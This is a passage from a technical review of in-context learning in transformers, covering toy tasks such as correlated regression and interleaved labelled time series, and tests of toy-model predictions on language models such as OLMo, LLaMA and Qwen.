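| With final normalisation | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Without it | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.11 | 44.44 |

The paper proves that the normalisation imposes a hard limit on the predictions, but the network fails just as badly without it, so the limit can't be the main reason for the errors. Naim, Bolte and Asher point to attention as a second cause. When the query was far outside the training range, the first layer's attention narrowed to the equivalent of about two tokens, leaving most of the examples unused. But making attention less sharp, even throughout training, did not solve the problem, so the explanation is incomplete.

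*Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports a related limit. A transformer trained on functions modelled on Legendre polynomials, another standard family, generalized to new functions of the kinds it had trained on but not to new kinds of problem.

The fixed limits could mislead anyone who repeats the clamping experiment, because a network that has reached the top of its range looks exactly like one that has learned to clamp. A threshold of 0.5 is safe, since pretraining outputs are often several times larger. If the threshold were near the largest outputs seen in pretraining, an experimenter could mistake the network's fixed limit for trained refusal.

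## Interleaved time series and recall by label

Regression prompts differ from text in two ways. Their examples are independent of one another, whereas neighbouring sentences usually concern the same things. Each prompt also contains a single task, whereas a document can leave a subject and return to it pages later. In prompts generated by Markov chains and automata, successive symbols depend on one another, but each prompt still contains a single task.

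### Correlated inputs in linear regression

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, keep linear regression but make the inputs drift slowly through the prompt. Neighbouring inputs have a correlation $r$, and inputs $m$ places apart have a correlation $r^m$. With $k$ examples and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, linear attention then does as well as it would with a smaller number of independent examples:

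$$k_{\text{eff}} = k\,\frac{1+\sigma^2}{c+\sigma^2}.$$

The quantity $c$ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with every input in the prompt (itself included), averaged over all the inputs. If the inputs are independent, $c = 1$ and there is no loss. The formula assumes that the query is independent of the examples.

The table applies it to the prompts in the paper's experiments, which have 128 examples in 32 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.01. The last row is for a query that continues the drift. It gives the normalised error, ignoring noise, of a predictor that multiplies the latest output by $r$ and does nothing else. (Both rows are this reference's calculations.)

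| Correlation between neighbours | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of examples | 128 | 77 | 29 | 14 |
| Error from scaling the latest output | 1 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

By the earlier formula for the best single gradient step, reducing the number of examples from 128 to 14 raises the error from 0.20 to 0.70. But the examples still contain most of their information, because without noise least squares would recover the weights from any 32 of them. The effective length therefore measures how much of that information the learner can use. Errors calculated from it also approximated those of the softmax networks that Letey and colleagues trained.

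When the query continues the drift, every architecture does better, but softmax attention gains much more than linear attention. Softmax attention can concentrate on the few examples most similar to the query, while linear attention has only summary statistics of the whole prompt. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves a related result for sequences in which each number depends on the previous one. The error of a single layer of linear attention stays above some fixed level, however long the sequence is. Linear attention, which theorists often study, is therefore a poor guide to how transformers handle sequential data.

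As the last row of the table shows, with a correlation of 0.9 a network could reach an error of 0.19 without learning anything about the weights, so experiments that correlate the query with the examples need this simple predictor as a baseline. The theory also covers only correlations that die out well within the prompt. If they extend over a fixed fraction of it, the error no longer settles at a predictable value as the dimension grows.

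### More than one task in a prompt

A transformer can handle a change of task within a prompt if its training prompts contain such changes. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* trained networks on prompts with 30 examples in which the linear rule changed somewhere between the 10th and the 20th. The networks closely matched the optimal predictor, which averages over the possible change points. Before the change, their error was higher than that of a network given the change point in advance, because they had to allow for the possibility that the rule had already changed.

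Networks that were not trained on interleaved data do worse. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables, but never on both in one prompt. When a test prompt switched from linear to quadratic examples, the linear ones interfered with the predictions. More linear examples increased the error, and more quadratic ones reduced it with diminishing returns. Even the best predictor for the training prompts would make such errors, because it would assign zero probability to a switch, so the interference need not be a weakness of in-context learning.

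In these prompts the old task never comes back, so a network can discard it. If a task does return later, the network has to retain what it has learned about the task and retrieve it.

### A toy with interruptions and returns

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, built a class with this property. Each task is a time series of five-dimensional vectors, which an orthogonal matrix $U$ generates:

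$$x_{i+1} = U x_i.$$

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so every vector in the series is as long as the first. The first vector is Gaussian, with an average squared length of 1, so always predicting zero gives a squared error of about 1.

For training, the researchers drew 40,000 matrices at random, gave each a single starting vector and ran each series for 251 steps. To make a prompt, they chose up to 25 of these series, favoring smaller numbers of series, and cut the prompt into segments at random places. Each segment came from one of the chosen series. If that series had already appeared, it continued from where it had stopped. A label marked the start of each segment, and a matching label marked its end.

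With two series $a$ and $b$ and the starting labels P and Q, a prompt might run:

> P a₀ a₁ a₂ a₃, Q b₀ b₁ b₂, P a₄ a₅

The second P marks where series $a$ resumes. P may label a different series in the next prompt, so the network's weights cannot store which series a label refers to.

In standard associative recall, the answer is in the prompt and the network only has to copy it. Here the answer, $a_4$, has not yet appeared. An induction head that found the earlier P would wrongly copy $a_0$. The network has to find the last value of the right series, $a_3$, and apply that series' matrix to it.

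The learner is a transformer with 12 layers and 2.42 million parameters. It predicts the next vector at every position, but the loss excludes positions where a label comes next. One training run took about five days on one graphics card, compared with seven hours for the standard linear regression experiment.

### Why six values determine a series

The matrix has 25 unknown entries. Each step from one value to the next gives five equations, so five steps are enough, and five steps take six values. Written with the values as columns, the equations are

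$$U\,[x_0\; x_1\; x_2\; x_3\; x_4] = [x_1\; x_2\; x_3\; x_4\; x_5],$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the matrix on the left gives $U$.

In two dimensions, three values are enough. Suppose a series begins $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(-0.28, 0.96)$. The first step shows that $U$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Since $(0.6, 0.8)$ is $0.6\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,1)$, the second step then gives

$$U(0,1) = \frac{(-0.28,\, 0.96) - 0.6\,(0.6,\, 0.8)}{0.8} = (-0.8,\, 0.6).$$

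These two results are the columns of $U$, and every later value follows.

With fewer values, the best predictor is a version of minimum-norm least squares, which predicts zero in the directions not yet seen. Knowing that $U$ is orthogonal fixes the length of the missing part but does not improve the prediction, because opposite directions are equally likely and the average is still zero. Daniels and colleagues use this predictor, computed with a pseudoinverse, as their baseline. It is exact from the seventh value on.

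### The order in which the abilities appear

The test prompts begin with ten values from each of several series. A label then shows which series resumes, and ten more of its values follow. The researchers measured the median squared error at each position throughout training.

The network gradually learned to predict the first series in a prompt, and eventually came close to the baseline on that series' early values. Early in training, it did much worse on the third series than on the first, because the earlier series interfered. This changed at about 2 million training prompts, and by about 4 million the network could start afresh on a new series quite well.

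The transformer also became good at continuing a series that had returned, if it had already seen one value after the label. After 20 million prompts, with two series to choose from, its error on the second value was about 0.02. It learned to predict the first value from the label alone much later. Its error on the first value stayed high until about 15 million prompts with one earlier series, or about 25 million with five, and then fell sharply.

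This order is surprising because the label already identifies the series. A network that could use the label to predict the first value could also use it to predict the second, so one might expect the network to learn to predict the first value no later than the second.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that a model has little pressure to learn a better method when its current one works at most positions. The training prompts make this plausible. By this reference's estimate, a prompt with five series has about 230 values, of which only about six are the first value of a returning series. Nearly half of all prompts contain just one series, so the model doesn't have to choose between series. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition makes sparse attention patterns suddenly appear sooner, including in an associative recall task. More frequent returns might therefore make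 the ability appear earlier in training, which would be easy to test.

### Recall by label and inference from the observed value

A network could continue a returning series in two ways. It could look up the series by its label, or it could ignore the label, wait for the first new value and check which earlier series that value continues. Because there is no noise, a value equal to $U_a$ times the last value of series $a$ is enough to identify the series as $a$. The second method cannot predict the first new value, but it works for all the later ones.

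Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish the two methods after the first value, because the label and the value always agree. Daniels and colleagues therefore changed the test prompts in four ways.

| Change to the test prompt | First value after the label | Later values |
|---|---|---|
| Old series returns with another old series' label | error rises late in training | almost unaffected |
| All old series lead to the same next value | predicted well late in training | large errors |
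| Old series returns with an unused label | error stays near 1 | good at first, worse after about 30 million prompts |
| New series begins with an old series' label | follows the label | as good as with a new label |

**Swapped labels.** When series $a$ returned with the label of series $b$, the error on the first value rose at the stage of training where it normally falls. The network was presumably predicting the next value of $b$. From the second value on, its errors were almost the same as with the right label, so it must have been identifying the series from the values.

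The second test synchronises the states of the series so that the first value after a return can't be used to tell which series has returned. The researchers picked one vector and ran every series backwards from it, so that all of them would reach this vector at the moment of return. The network can then tell which series to continue only from the label. With two series, it failed to use the label, and its error on the second value was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 on ordinary prompts.

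The failure is worse than a preference for the second method would explain. By this report's calculation, a predictor that ignored the label and averaged the two possible continuations would have an error of about 0.5. The network did worse than that, no better than always answering zero. It was also still inaccurate on the third value, although the second value had already identified the series. Its method resembles Bayesian inference on ordinary prompts but breaks down on prompts unlike any in training.

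Since all the series in these prompts lead to the same vector, a network could predict the first value by averaging their continuations, without using the label. Yet the network learned to predict it only at the same late stage as on ordinary prompts, so before then it was apparently not computing the possible continuations at all.

**Unused and reused labels.** One of the other two tests showed that labels can also affect predictions after the first value. When an old series returned with an unused label, the network at first continued it correctly from the second value on. After about 30 million prompts, soon after it had learned to use labels for recall, it began to treat the series as at least partly new. In the other test, a new series arrived with an old label, and the network used the values to identify the series as new.

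### Separate circuits for consecutive values

The researchers also used edge pruning to look for the parts of the network that predict the first and second values after the label. Edge pruning removes as many connections between a network's components as possible while keeping the error on one task low. They ran it separately for each value, using prompts with five earlier series.

| Part of the network | Connections | Error on first value | Error on second value |
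|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Pruned for the first value | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Pruned for the second value | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Each small circuit does its own task fairly well and the other one badly, and the two have no connection in common. Daniels and colleagues take this as evidence of separate mechanisms. But random sets of 200 and 40 connections would usually have none in common either, so the lack of overlap supports their conclusion only if two pruning runs for the same task would share many connections, which the paper doesn't test. Each circuit's errors on the other task are better evidence, but the analysis used a single arrangement of series and a network from an earlier training run, whose matrices came from a slightly different distribution.

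The pruning and swapped-label results together are good evidence that this network predicts the first value of a returning series differently from the later ones. An experimenter who averaged the error over all the values after the label would have missed this difference and probably concluded that recall improves gradually.

### The check on OLMo

To look for a similar gap in a language model, Daniels and colleagues used checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Each prompt contained two Spanish sentences with English translations and a third sentence to translate. The labels were "X:" and "Y:" instead of "Spanish:" and "English:", so the model had to infer from the examples that "Y:" marked the English translation. They tested each checkpoint on 100 sentences and measured how often it got the first and the second token of the translation right.

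Accuracy on the first token rose abruptly around 50,000 training steps, or roughly 210 billion tokens. Accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap between the two disappeared when the prompt included the labels "Spanish:" and "English:". The early checkpoints could therefore begin a translation, but they couldn't infer the task from two examples without the labels.

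This control rules out the simplest objection, that first words are just harder to translate, but the gap in OLMo could still come from the usual advantage of continuing a sentence over starting one. The first English word in the prompt indicates that the answer is in English, and ordinary grammar narrows down the next word. Predicting the second token of a translation may therefore require much less than predicting the second value in the toy, which requires recalling the right matrix.

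In a further test, the last label was "Z:", which had not appeared before. Accuracy on the second token hardly changed. The researchers regard this as a match with the toy network, but it matches only the earlier part of that network's training, since an unused label later disrupted its predictions. Accuracy on the first token swung widely between checkpoints, and the researchers do not explain why. With 100 sentences, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can detect only large gaps.

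The check supports the prediction that starting and continuing a task improve at different times. It doesn't show that OLMo uses two mechanisms, because nobody swapped labels between competing tasks or pruned the model. Later work on the same model also found that it learns the parts of an in-context task at different times. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the model could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint, but retrieving a label by its class was the last ability it learned. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the requested value began to outweigh the closest example between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training, well before accuracy rose above chance.

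### Training loss as a predictor of new abilities

*Emergence, pretraining loss and associative recall*, a 2025 workshop paper on the same toy model, explores the idea that a new ability appears when the overall training loss reaches a certain level, whatever the size of the network. Daniels and colleagues report measurements for four networks with 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters. Larger networks learned to recall by label after fewer prompts, but with one exception in the smallest network, they all did so at a loss of about 0.065 on new series. The networks' predictions of the second value began to improve at a loss slightly above 0.1.

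The result would be useful to anyone forecasting an ability from a loss curve. However, the loss is an average that includes the predictions used to measure the ability, so the two will agree to some extent by construction. The levels also depend on how often series return in the training prompts, so they would have to be measured again for any other mixture.

The largest network also overfit the limited pool of training series. Its error on those series fell below that of the baseline, which is possible only if it had memorised some of them, because the first values of a new series are unpredictable. Meanwhile, its error on new series rose. The medium-sized network eventually got worse for the same reason, so the researchers used the version from before then, after 62.5 million prompts.

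### When to choose interleaved series

This class can be used to study prompts that contain several tasks, for example to test whether a model can leave one task, return to it, and use a label to identify the right one. Researchers can also study how a model starts an answer separately from how it continues one, which is impossible when every answer is a single number.

The toy's labels are simpler than those in text. They are never ambiguous, have no meaning before the prompt begins, and point to a task without describing it. All the tasks are of the same kind, and knowing one series doesn't help with another. The lack of noise matters most for the main result, because it lets a single value identify the series. If the values were noisy, the second method would need several of them, and the label would be more useful to a network. Adding noise would show whether the division of labour comes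 from transformers or from this toy.

The richer design makes results harder to interpret. In linear regression, a large error means that the network fitted the function badly, but here the network may have failed to start afresh, to store the matrix, to find the right series or to apply its matrix. Separating some of these failures took four altered prompts, each of which differs from the training data in a way that could itself cause errors. The task also lacks an exact solution for a small version of the network, like the one that let von Oswald and colleagues compare trained weights with a known rule.

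Daniels and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler version in which every series repeats one vector. The network can then predict the first value after a label by copying it from the prompt, and the second by repeating the value just seen. This version is adequate for studying when label lookup appears, but it can't show how a network continues a returning task, because predicting the second value no longer requires memory of the earlier segment.

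## Testing a toy result on real language models

Almost all the networks described so far were trained on sequences that they could predict well only by learning from the examples. Language models are instead pretrained to predict ordinary text, and the ability to learn from examples appears as a by-product. A toy result may therefore concern a different ability, even though both are called in-context learning.

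### The objection about the training objective

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) challenges the idea that in-context learning is gradient descent by separating two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights with which reading the examples amounts to gradient descent. The second is that reading the examples amounts to gradient descent for every transformer pretrained on natural text and every well-defined task. The gradient-step construction proves a case of the first hypothesis, but it is not evidence about which weights pretraining on text produces.

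Toy training also makes the problem easier in two ways. The network trains on the same family of tasks it is tested on, so a network tested on linear regression has usually been trained on nothing else. And every training sequence has the same form, with inputs and outputs alternating up to a query, so the network never has to infer that its input consists of examples. Shen and colleagues consider it misleading to use "in-context learning" for both this ability and that of real language models.

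The weights in the construction also differ from those of real models. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. In GPT-J, the ability to classify news articles from examples hardly changed over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing, so it can't depend on one exact setting of the weights. The comparison of zeros is the weaker argument, because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its information. With rotated coordinates, the same calculation might need no zeros. The number of directions that a matrix maps to zero would be a better measure, since rotation doesn't change it.

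The objection doesn't apply to every toy model. Xie and colleagues trained networks only on documents, and these still learned from prompts. However, the networks could recognise only familiar concepts, so the toy model that best avoids the objection doesn't explain how a model learns a new task. Text also contains glossaries, tables and worked exercises, which resemble few-shot prompts, so the two kinds of training differ only in degree.

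Another reply is that a toy model doesn't have to resemble a language model to refute a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. For example, Tong and Pehlevan's multilayer perceptrons show that in-context learning doesn't always need attention, and the networks of Singh, Chan and colleagues show that it can fade even as the training loss falls.

The objection is a good reason to doubt claims about how language models themselves work, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. They need testing on language models. The table lists four kinds of test, from weakest evidence to strongest.

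| Test | What a success supports | What counts against the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the language model the toy's task | the model can do the task | it does worse than a crude rule |
| Compare its answers with a proposed rule | it behaves like the rule on the prompts tested | its answers change where the rule's answers would not |
| Look inside for a predicted structure | the structure exists and affects the answers | the structure is missing, or removing it changes nothing |
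| Predict a new measurement | the toy captures something that carries over | the effect is absent in an experiment able to detect it |

### Giving a language model the toy's task

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that Claude 3, GPT-4 and other language models can do linear and nonlinear regression from examples in the prompt. They rivalled standard methods such as linear regression and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. As the number of examples grew, the best models came close to the performance of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. The models had no explicit training in regression, so the ability doesn't require the training objective used for toy models.

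The result doesn't show how the models make their predictions, since several fitting rules give the same predictions on ordinary prompts. The altered prompts from the section on linear regression, such as a query at right angles to all the examples, would help distinguish between these rules, and they require no access to the model's weights.

Such tests still have to account for the language model's prior. Suppose the prompt shows the input (4, 0, 0) with output 8 and the input (0, 2, 0) with output 6, followed by the query (0, 0, 3). Minimum-norm least squares predicts 0, because the examples contain no information about the third weight. Averaging the two outputs gives 7. A language model might well answer 12, because the first two weights are 2 and 3 and the next seems to be 4. That answer would be a sensible inference from a different prior. Least squares is the best predictor only if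 the weights come from the toy model's distribution, and nothing in the prompt indicates that they do.

Writing numbers as text causes another problem. A toy network receives each input as a vector, so inputs that are close in value are also close in the form the network receives. The strings "0.999" and "1.001" are close in value but differ in every digit, so a language model can treat them as close only if it has learned how numerals work. If the model fails at regression, it may be because it misinterpreted the numbers. An experimenter can check this by asking simpler questions about the same numbers, such as which of two is larger. The experimenter can also replace every digit consistently with an arbitrary letter. This keeps the pattern of symbols but prevents the model from using what it has learned about numerals, so any remaining success must come from the pattern.

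A model's success can also be misleading if the dataset or formula was in its training data. Well-known benchmark functions appear in textbooks and software manuals, so it is safer to draw new coefficients for every prompt. Many newer models can also reason at length or run code before they answer. A model that writes out the normal equations and solves them has done linear regression, but this is not evidence about what its layers do with the examples in a single pass. To test a claim about that pass, the experimenter has to make the model answer immediately.

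Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, gave GPT-4o-mini and a small Gemini model a classification task written as text. Every input is a vector

$$x = y\,\mu + z,$$

where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $\mu$ is a hidden direction of length $R$, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Each prompt listed the vectors with four decimals per number, and the model had to give the label of a new one. A stronger signal (a larger $R$) generally helped, though not in every setting.

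The optimum puts such scores in perspective. The best rule multiplies each example by its label, averages the results, and checks whether the query points the same way. With the weak signal in these experiments, $R = 0.3$, even someone who knew $\mu$ exactly would be right only 62% of the time. With 20 examples in 50 dimensions, the best rule would reach about 52%, so near-chance accuracy there is no failure. With the strong signal, $R = 6.45$, the rule would get practically every query right, even with five examples in 200 dimensions. Any clear shortfall then shows that the model isn't applying it. (The paper doesn't give these figures.)

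Chandrupatla and colleagues also hid the label of one example and asked the models to predict it. The models often did worse on these hidden labels than on new queries, which the researchers interpret as a difference between memorising and generalising. But the examples are independent, so predicting a hidden label from the others is the same statistical problem as predicting the label of a new query with one fewer example. The gap more likely comes from the format of the prompt or from chance.

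The same paper describes a more informative test of mechanism, which compares TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, with one gradient step and with GD++ on linear regression and then on sine waves. The paper gives no results for this test, so it isn't evidence for either side. The test should also include least squares as a baseline, because a model can beat one gradient step without using gradient descent.

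### Comparing behaviour with the proposed rule

If a language model follows a certain rule, changing the prompt should affect its answers in the same way it affects the rule's answers. Shen and colleagues apply this test to the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent sums the errors over all examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, but language models are known to be sensitive to it.

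The order does matter if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. The two examples from the section on linear regression, the input (1, 0) with output 1 and the input (1, 1) with output 3, show this with a step size of 1/2.

| Method | Resulting weights | Prediction for the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples in one step | (2, 1.5) | 2 |
| (1, 0) first, then (1, 1) | (1.75, 1.25) | 1.75 |
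| (1, 1) first, then (1, 0) | (1.25, 1.5) | 1.25 |

The construction by Akyürek and colleagues works through the examples in order, so showing that in-context learning is sensitive to order isn't enough to rule it out. Shen and colleagues therefore measured how large the effect is. They gave LLaMA-7B eight news articles labeled by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders, using ordinary gradient descent and two variants that depend on order. In-context learning was clearly more sensitive to order than any of the three kinds of fine-tuning.

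This is good evidence against an exact match, but the argument rules out too much. Least squares, ridge regression and the Bayes-optimal predictor for independent examples also ignore order, so the test rejects them too. It might even reject the toy models, because the small transformers of Xie and colleagues were also sensitive to order. A fairer comparison would run the test on a toy transformer that closely follows least squares. If reordering the examples changed its predictions about as much as it changes LLaMA's, order sensitivity would not distinguish the two.

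Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods had in common. The outputs from two prompts with the same examples in a different order agreed much more with each other than with those of a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

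| Fine-tuning examples | AGNews | CB | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 | 39 | 49 | 36 |
| 512 | 69 | 72 | 75 | 65 |

According to the paper, the accuracy with 512 examples is about the same as in-context learning achieves with far fewer. This is strong evidence against the idea, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Dai and colleagues, that reading examples is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model on them.

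This evidence counts less against the claim from linear regression, in which a transformer takes a few gradient steps on a small linear model inside its activations. To approximate this, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible internal model. When they compared fine-tuned versions of LLaMA that differed in learning rate and training time, most pairs also had little overlap in their most probable tokens. By this measure, gradient descent with one setting isn't equivalent to gradient descent with another, so a low overlap with in-context learning can't rule out every form of gradient descent.

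Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. They concede that a version limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples would be more reasonable than the universal one they tested. Nobody could refute such a version unless it specified the internal model and the number of steps.

### Looking inside for task vectors

A toy can also imply that a particular structure exists inside a language model. One candidate is the task vector, a single internal vector that carries the task from one prompt to another. Suppose the prompt is

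> hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →

An experimenter records the model's internal vector at the last arrow and inserts it at the arrow of a new prompt with no examples, "big →". The model then often answers "small".

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to work out what a task vector might contain. In their toy model, each output is a vector $y = Wx$, and a blank token replaces the arrow between input and output. They analysed linear attention and found weight settings at which training could stop. At these settings, one layer joins each input to its output, the remaining layers carry out GD++, and the blank tokens collect weighted sums of the examples. A task vector would then be a single artificial example, with input $\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output $\bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$.

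This has a consequence that one can test. After a single example, one gradient step predicts

$$\hat y = \bar y\,(\bar x^\top x_{\text{query}}),$$

which is a multiple of $\bar y$ whatever the query is. Now take a task that works in both directions, such as swapping the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". If $x$ must lead to $y$ and $y$ must lead back to $x$, both have to be multiples of $\bar y$, so one is a multiple of the other. Applying the rule twice has to restore the original, which leaves only $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Task vectors should therefore fail on two-way tasks, except for copying and perhaps for antonyms, if opposite words have roughly opposite vectors.

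Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | One way, examples | One way, task vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
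| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |

The upper-case task is the clearest test, because the model does it perfectly from examples in both directions, while the task vector succeeds little more than half the time on the two-way version. The vector's failure on two-way translation is less informative, because the model succeeds only about half the time even with the full prompt. Nobody seems to have noticed this weakness before the toy model gave a reason to look for it, which makes the result much better evidence than an explanation fitted to known results.

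But the formula fits less well than the last two columns suggest. If every prediction is a multiple of $\bar y$, a task vector can't turn 26 small letters into 26 different capitals either, yet Llama did this with 91% accuracy. The model must be adding something of its own, such as the letter it has just read. Suppose that each letter's vector records which letter it is and has one more coordinate, −1 for lower case and 1 for upper case. Keeping the letter and flipping the sign of that coordinate gives the right capital. It also turns capitals back into small letters, so a model that could do this would solve the two-way task as well. The original formula rules out both tasks and this amended version allows both, whereas Llama did one and failed at the other. (The paper doesn't discuss this difficulty.)

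A simpler explanation is possible. The vector comes from the end of a prompt that has its own query. If that query was a lowercase letter, the vector may already contain "answer in upper case", which is right for only half of the new inputs. An experimenter could test this by comparing accuracy when the original query and the new input have the same case with accuracy when they don't. If the simpler explanation is right, accuracy should be nearly perfect when the cases match and almost zero when they differ. If the vector acts as a single mixed example, the match should matter much less.

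Other results are also mixed. In the linear toy, a task vector performed about as well as one real example. In Llama-13B, both scored about 69% on factual knowledge, but on linguistic tasks the vector scored 85% and one real example only 56%. This may be because a mixture of ten examples is more typical than a single random one. The theory also implied that later examples should contribute more to the vector, which roughly matched the changes Dong and colleagues saw when they altered each example in turn. Finally, they reasoned that every arrow should act as an extra example, so they inserted vectors at all the arrows. With four examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks, but only from 70.4% to 72.5%.

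### Predicting a result at a larger scale

A more demanding test is to derive a measurable quantity from a toy model and then look for it in language models. In *"Short-length" Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend "Long-length" Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) derived from linear regression that robustness after adversarial training should depend on the square root of the test length divided by the training length, and they found a matching correlation in five language models. Such a correlation is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its exact form, because the ratio without the square root would often correlate with the outcome too. The OLMo check by Daniels and colleagues was also a test of this kind, but its sampling error was too large to rule out other explanations.

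The largest test so far concerns architectures instead of function classes. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 language models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of text to check predictions from an earlier paper in the same series. The models in that paper had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained on artificial tasks. One prediction was that transformers would benefit from Canon layers, which mix each token's vector directly with those of the three tokens before it.

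In an earlier check with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the differences between models were smaller than those between random seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, the models with Canon layers scored higher in all eight matched comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer tokens.

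Allen-Zhu had also predicted from the small models that Canon layers would make gated linear attention, a simple architecture with a running state, perform as well as the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet. The two scored within 0.3 points of each other on the benchmark average at all three sizes. This prediction is more specific than "Canon layers help", and few people would have made it without the small experiments.

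The models' recall of information from a prompt also fits the earlier results on symbolic tasks, where networks with a running state had trouble looking things up. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences with people's birth years, placed unrelated text between them, and asked for one of the years. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 unrelated tokens, the transformers stayed above 99%, while the models with a running state scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were still above 97%, and no model with a running state exceeded 73.3%. Models with a running state seem to learn this skill slowly from text. The capacity limit that applies to copying long strings doesn't explain their errors, because their states had more than enough room for five names and years.

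A popular recall test did not reveal this difference. It hides a sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text, and with about 500 tokens all the models scored at least 99.4%. The sentence stands out so much that any model can identify it as information to keep. The artificial labels in many associative recall tasks may stand out in the same way, so toy tasks meant to predict recall from ordinary text should use items that resemble their surroundings.

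One result supports the objection about the training objective. Allen-Zhu gave models the birth years of three people, paired each with a new person of the same age, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Even with no unrelated text in the prompt, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of such text removed most of that advantage. Yet small transformers with Canon layers had quickly become almost perfect at an artificial task with several such steps when trained on many examples of it. An architecture can thus easily learn a skill from dedicated examples but barely learn it from a trillion tokens of text. A toy model trained on prompts is therefore better evidence of what a network can learn from such prompts than of what a language model has learned.

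Allen-Zhu concludes that similar scores often mean only that an experiment can't distinguish two designs. That was true of Canon layers, but people could use the same explanation to excuse any failed prediction. To prevent this, the experimenter should say beforehand how large the effect ought to be, and show that the experiment can detect a known effect of that size. The evidence from the 64 runs is also limited, because Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different seeds, and because success with one set of artificial tasks doesn't show that results from linear regression or Markov chains will carry over to real language models.

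### Instructions and composed tasks

A result from a toy model can also fail to carry over because language models do something the toy model cannot represent. Plain function classes contain neither instructions nor tasks built from other tasks. Tong and colleagues, whose theory of unfamiliar instructions was discussed under labelled classification, also tested language models on both.

Suppose that, in this theory, each example adds 0.5 to the log odds of the right task, and one misleading instruction subtracts 5. Ten examples cancel the instruction's effect, and further examples outweigh it. If every example instead comes with its own misleading instruction that subtracts 0.6, the log odds fall by 0.1 with each example.

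To test this, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, up to 50 examples of three-digit addition with the wrong symbol. The answers were always sums, but the plus sign was replaced either by × throughout or by a symbol that changed between ×, / and − from one example to the next. They measured how much the probability of each correct digit changed as they added examples. With × throughout, the changes were large at first and then became smaller, while with changing symbols, large jumps continued late in the prompt. This fits the theory, but the test used a single query and measured the stability of the probabilities instead of accuracy. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can verify that the training text never used these symbols with sums.

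Examples also differ in how much evidence they carry. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. In a related test, the models had to name a sport for each country. Qwen3-235B was right 60% of the time with eight examples that pointed clearly to one rule, compared with 20% when the examples fitted several rules. Gaussian regression has no real counterpart to this, because its random examples are all about equally informative. The teaching sequences for Boolean functions come closer, and an experimenter could add deliberately ambiguous examples to them.

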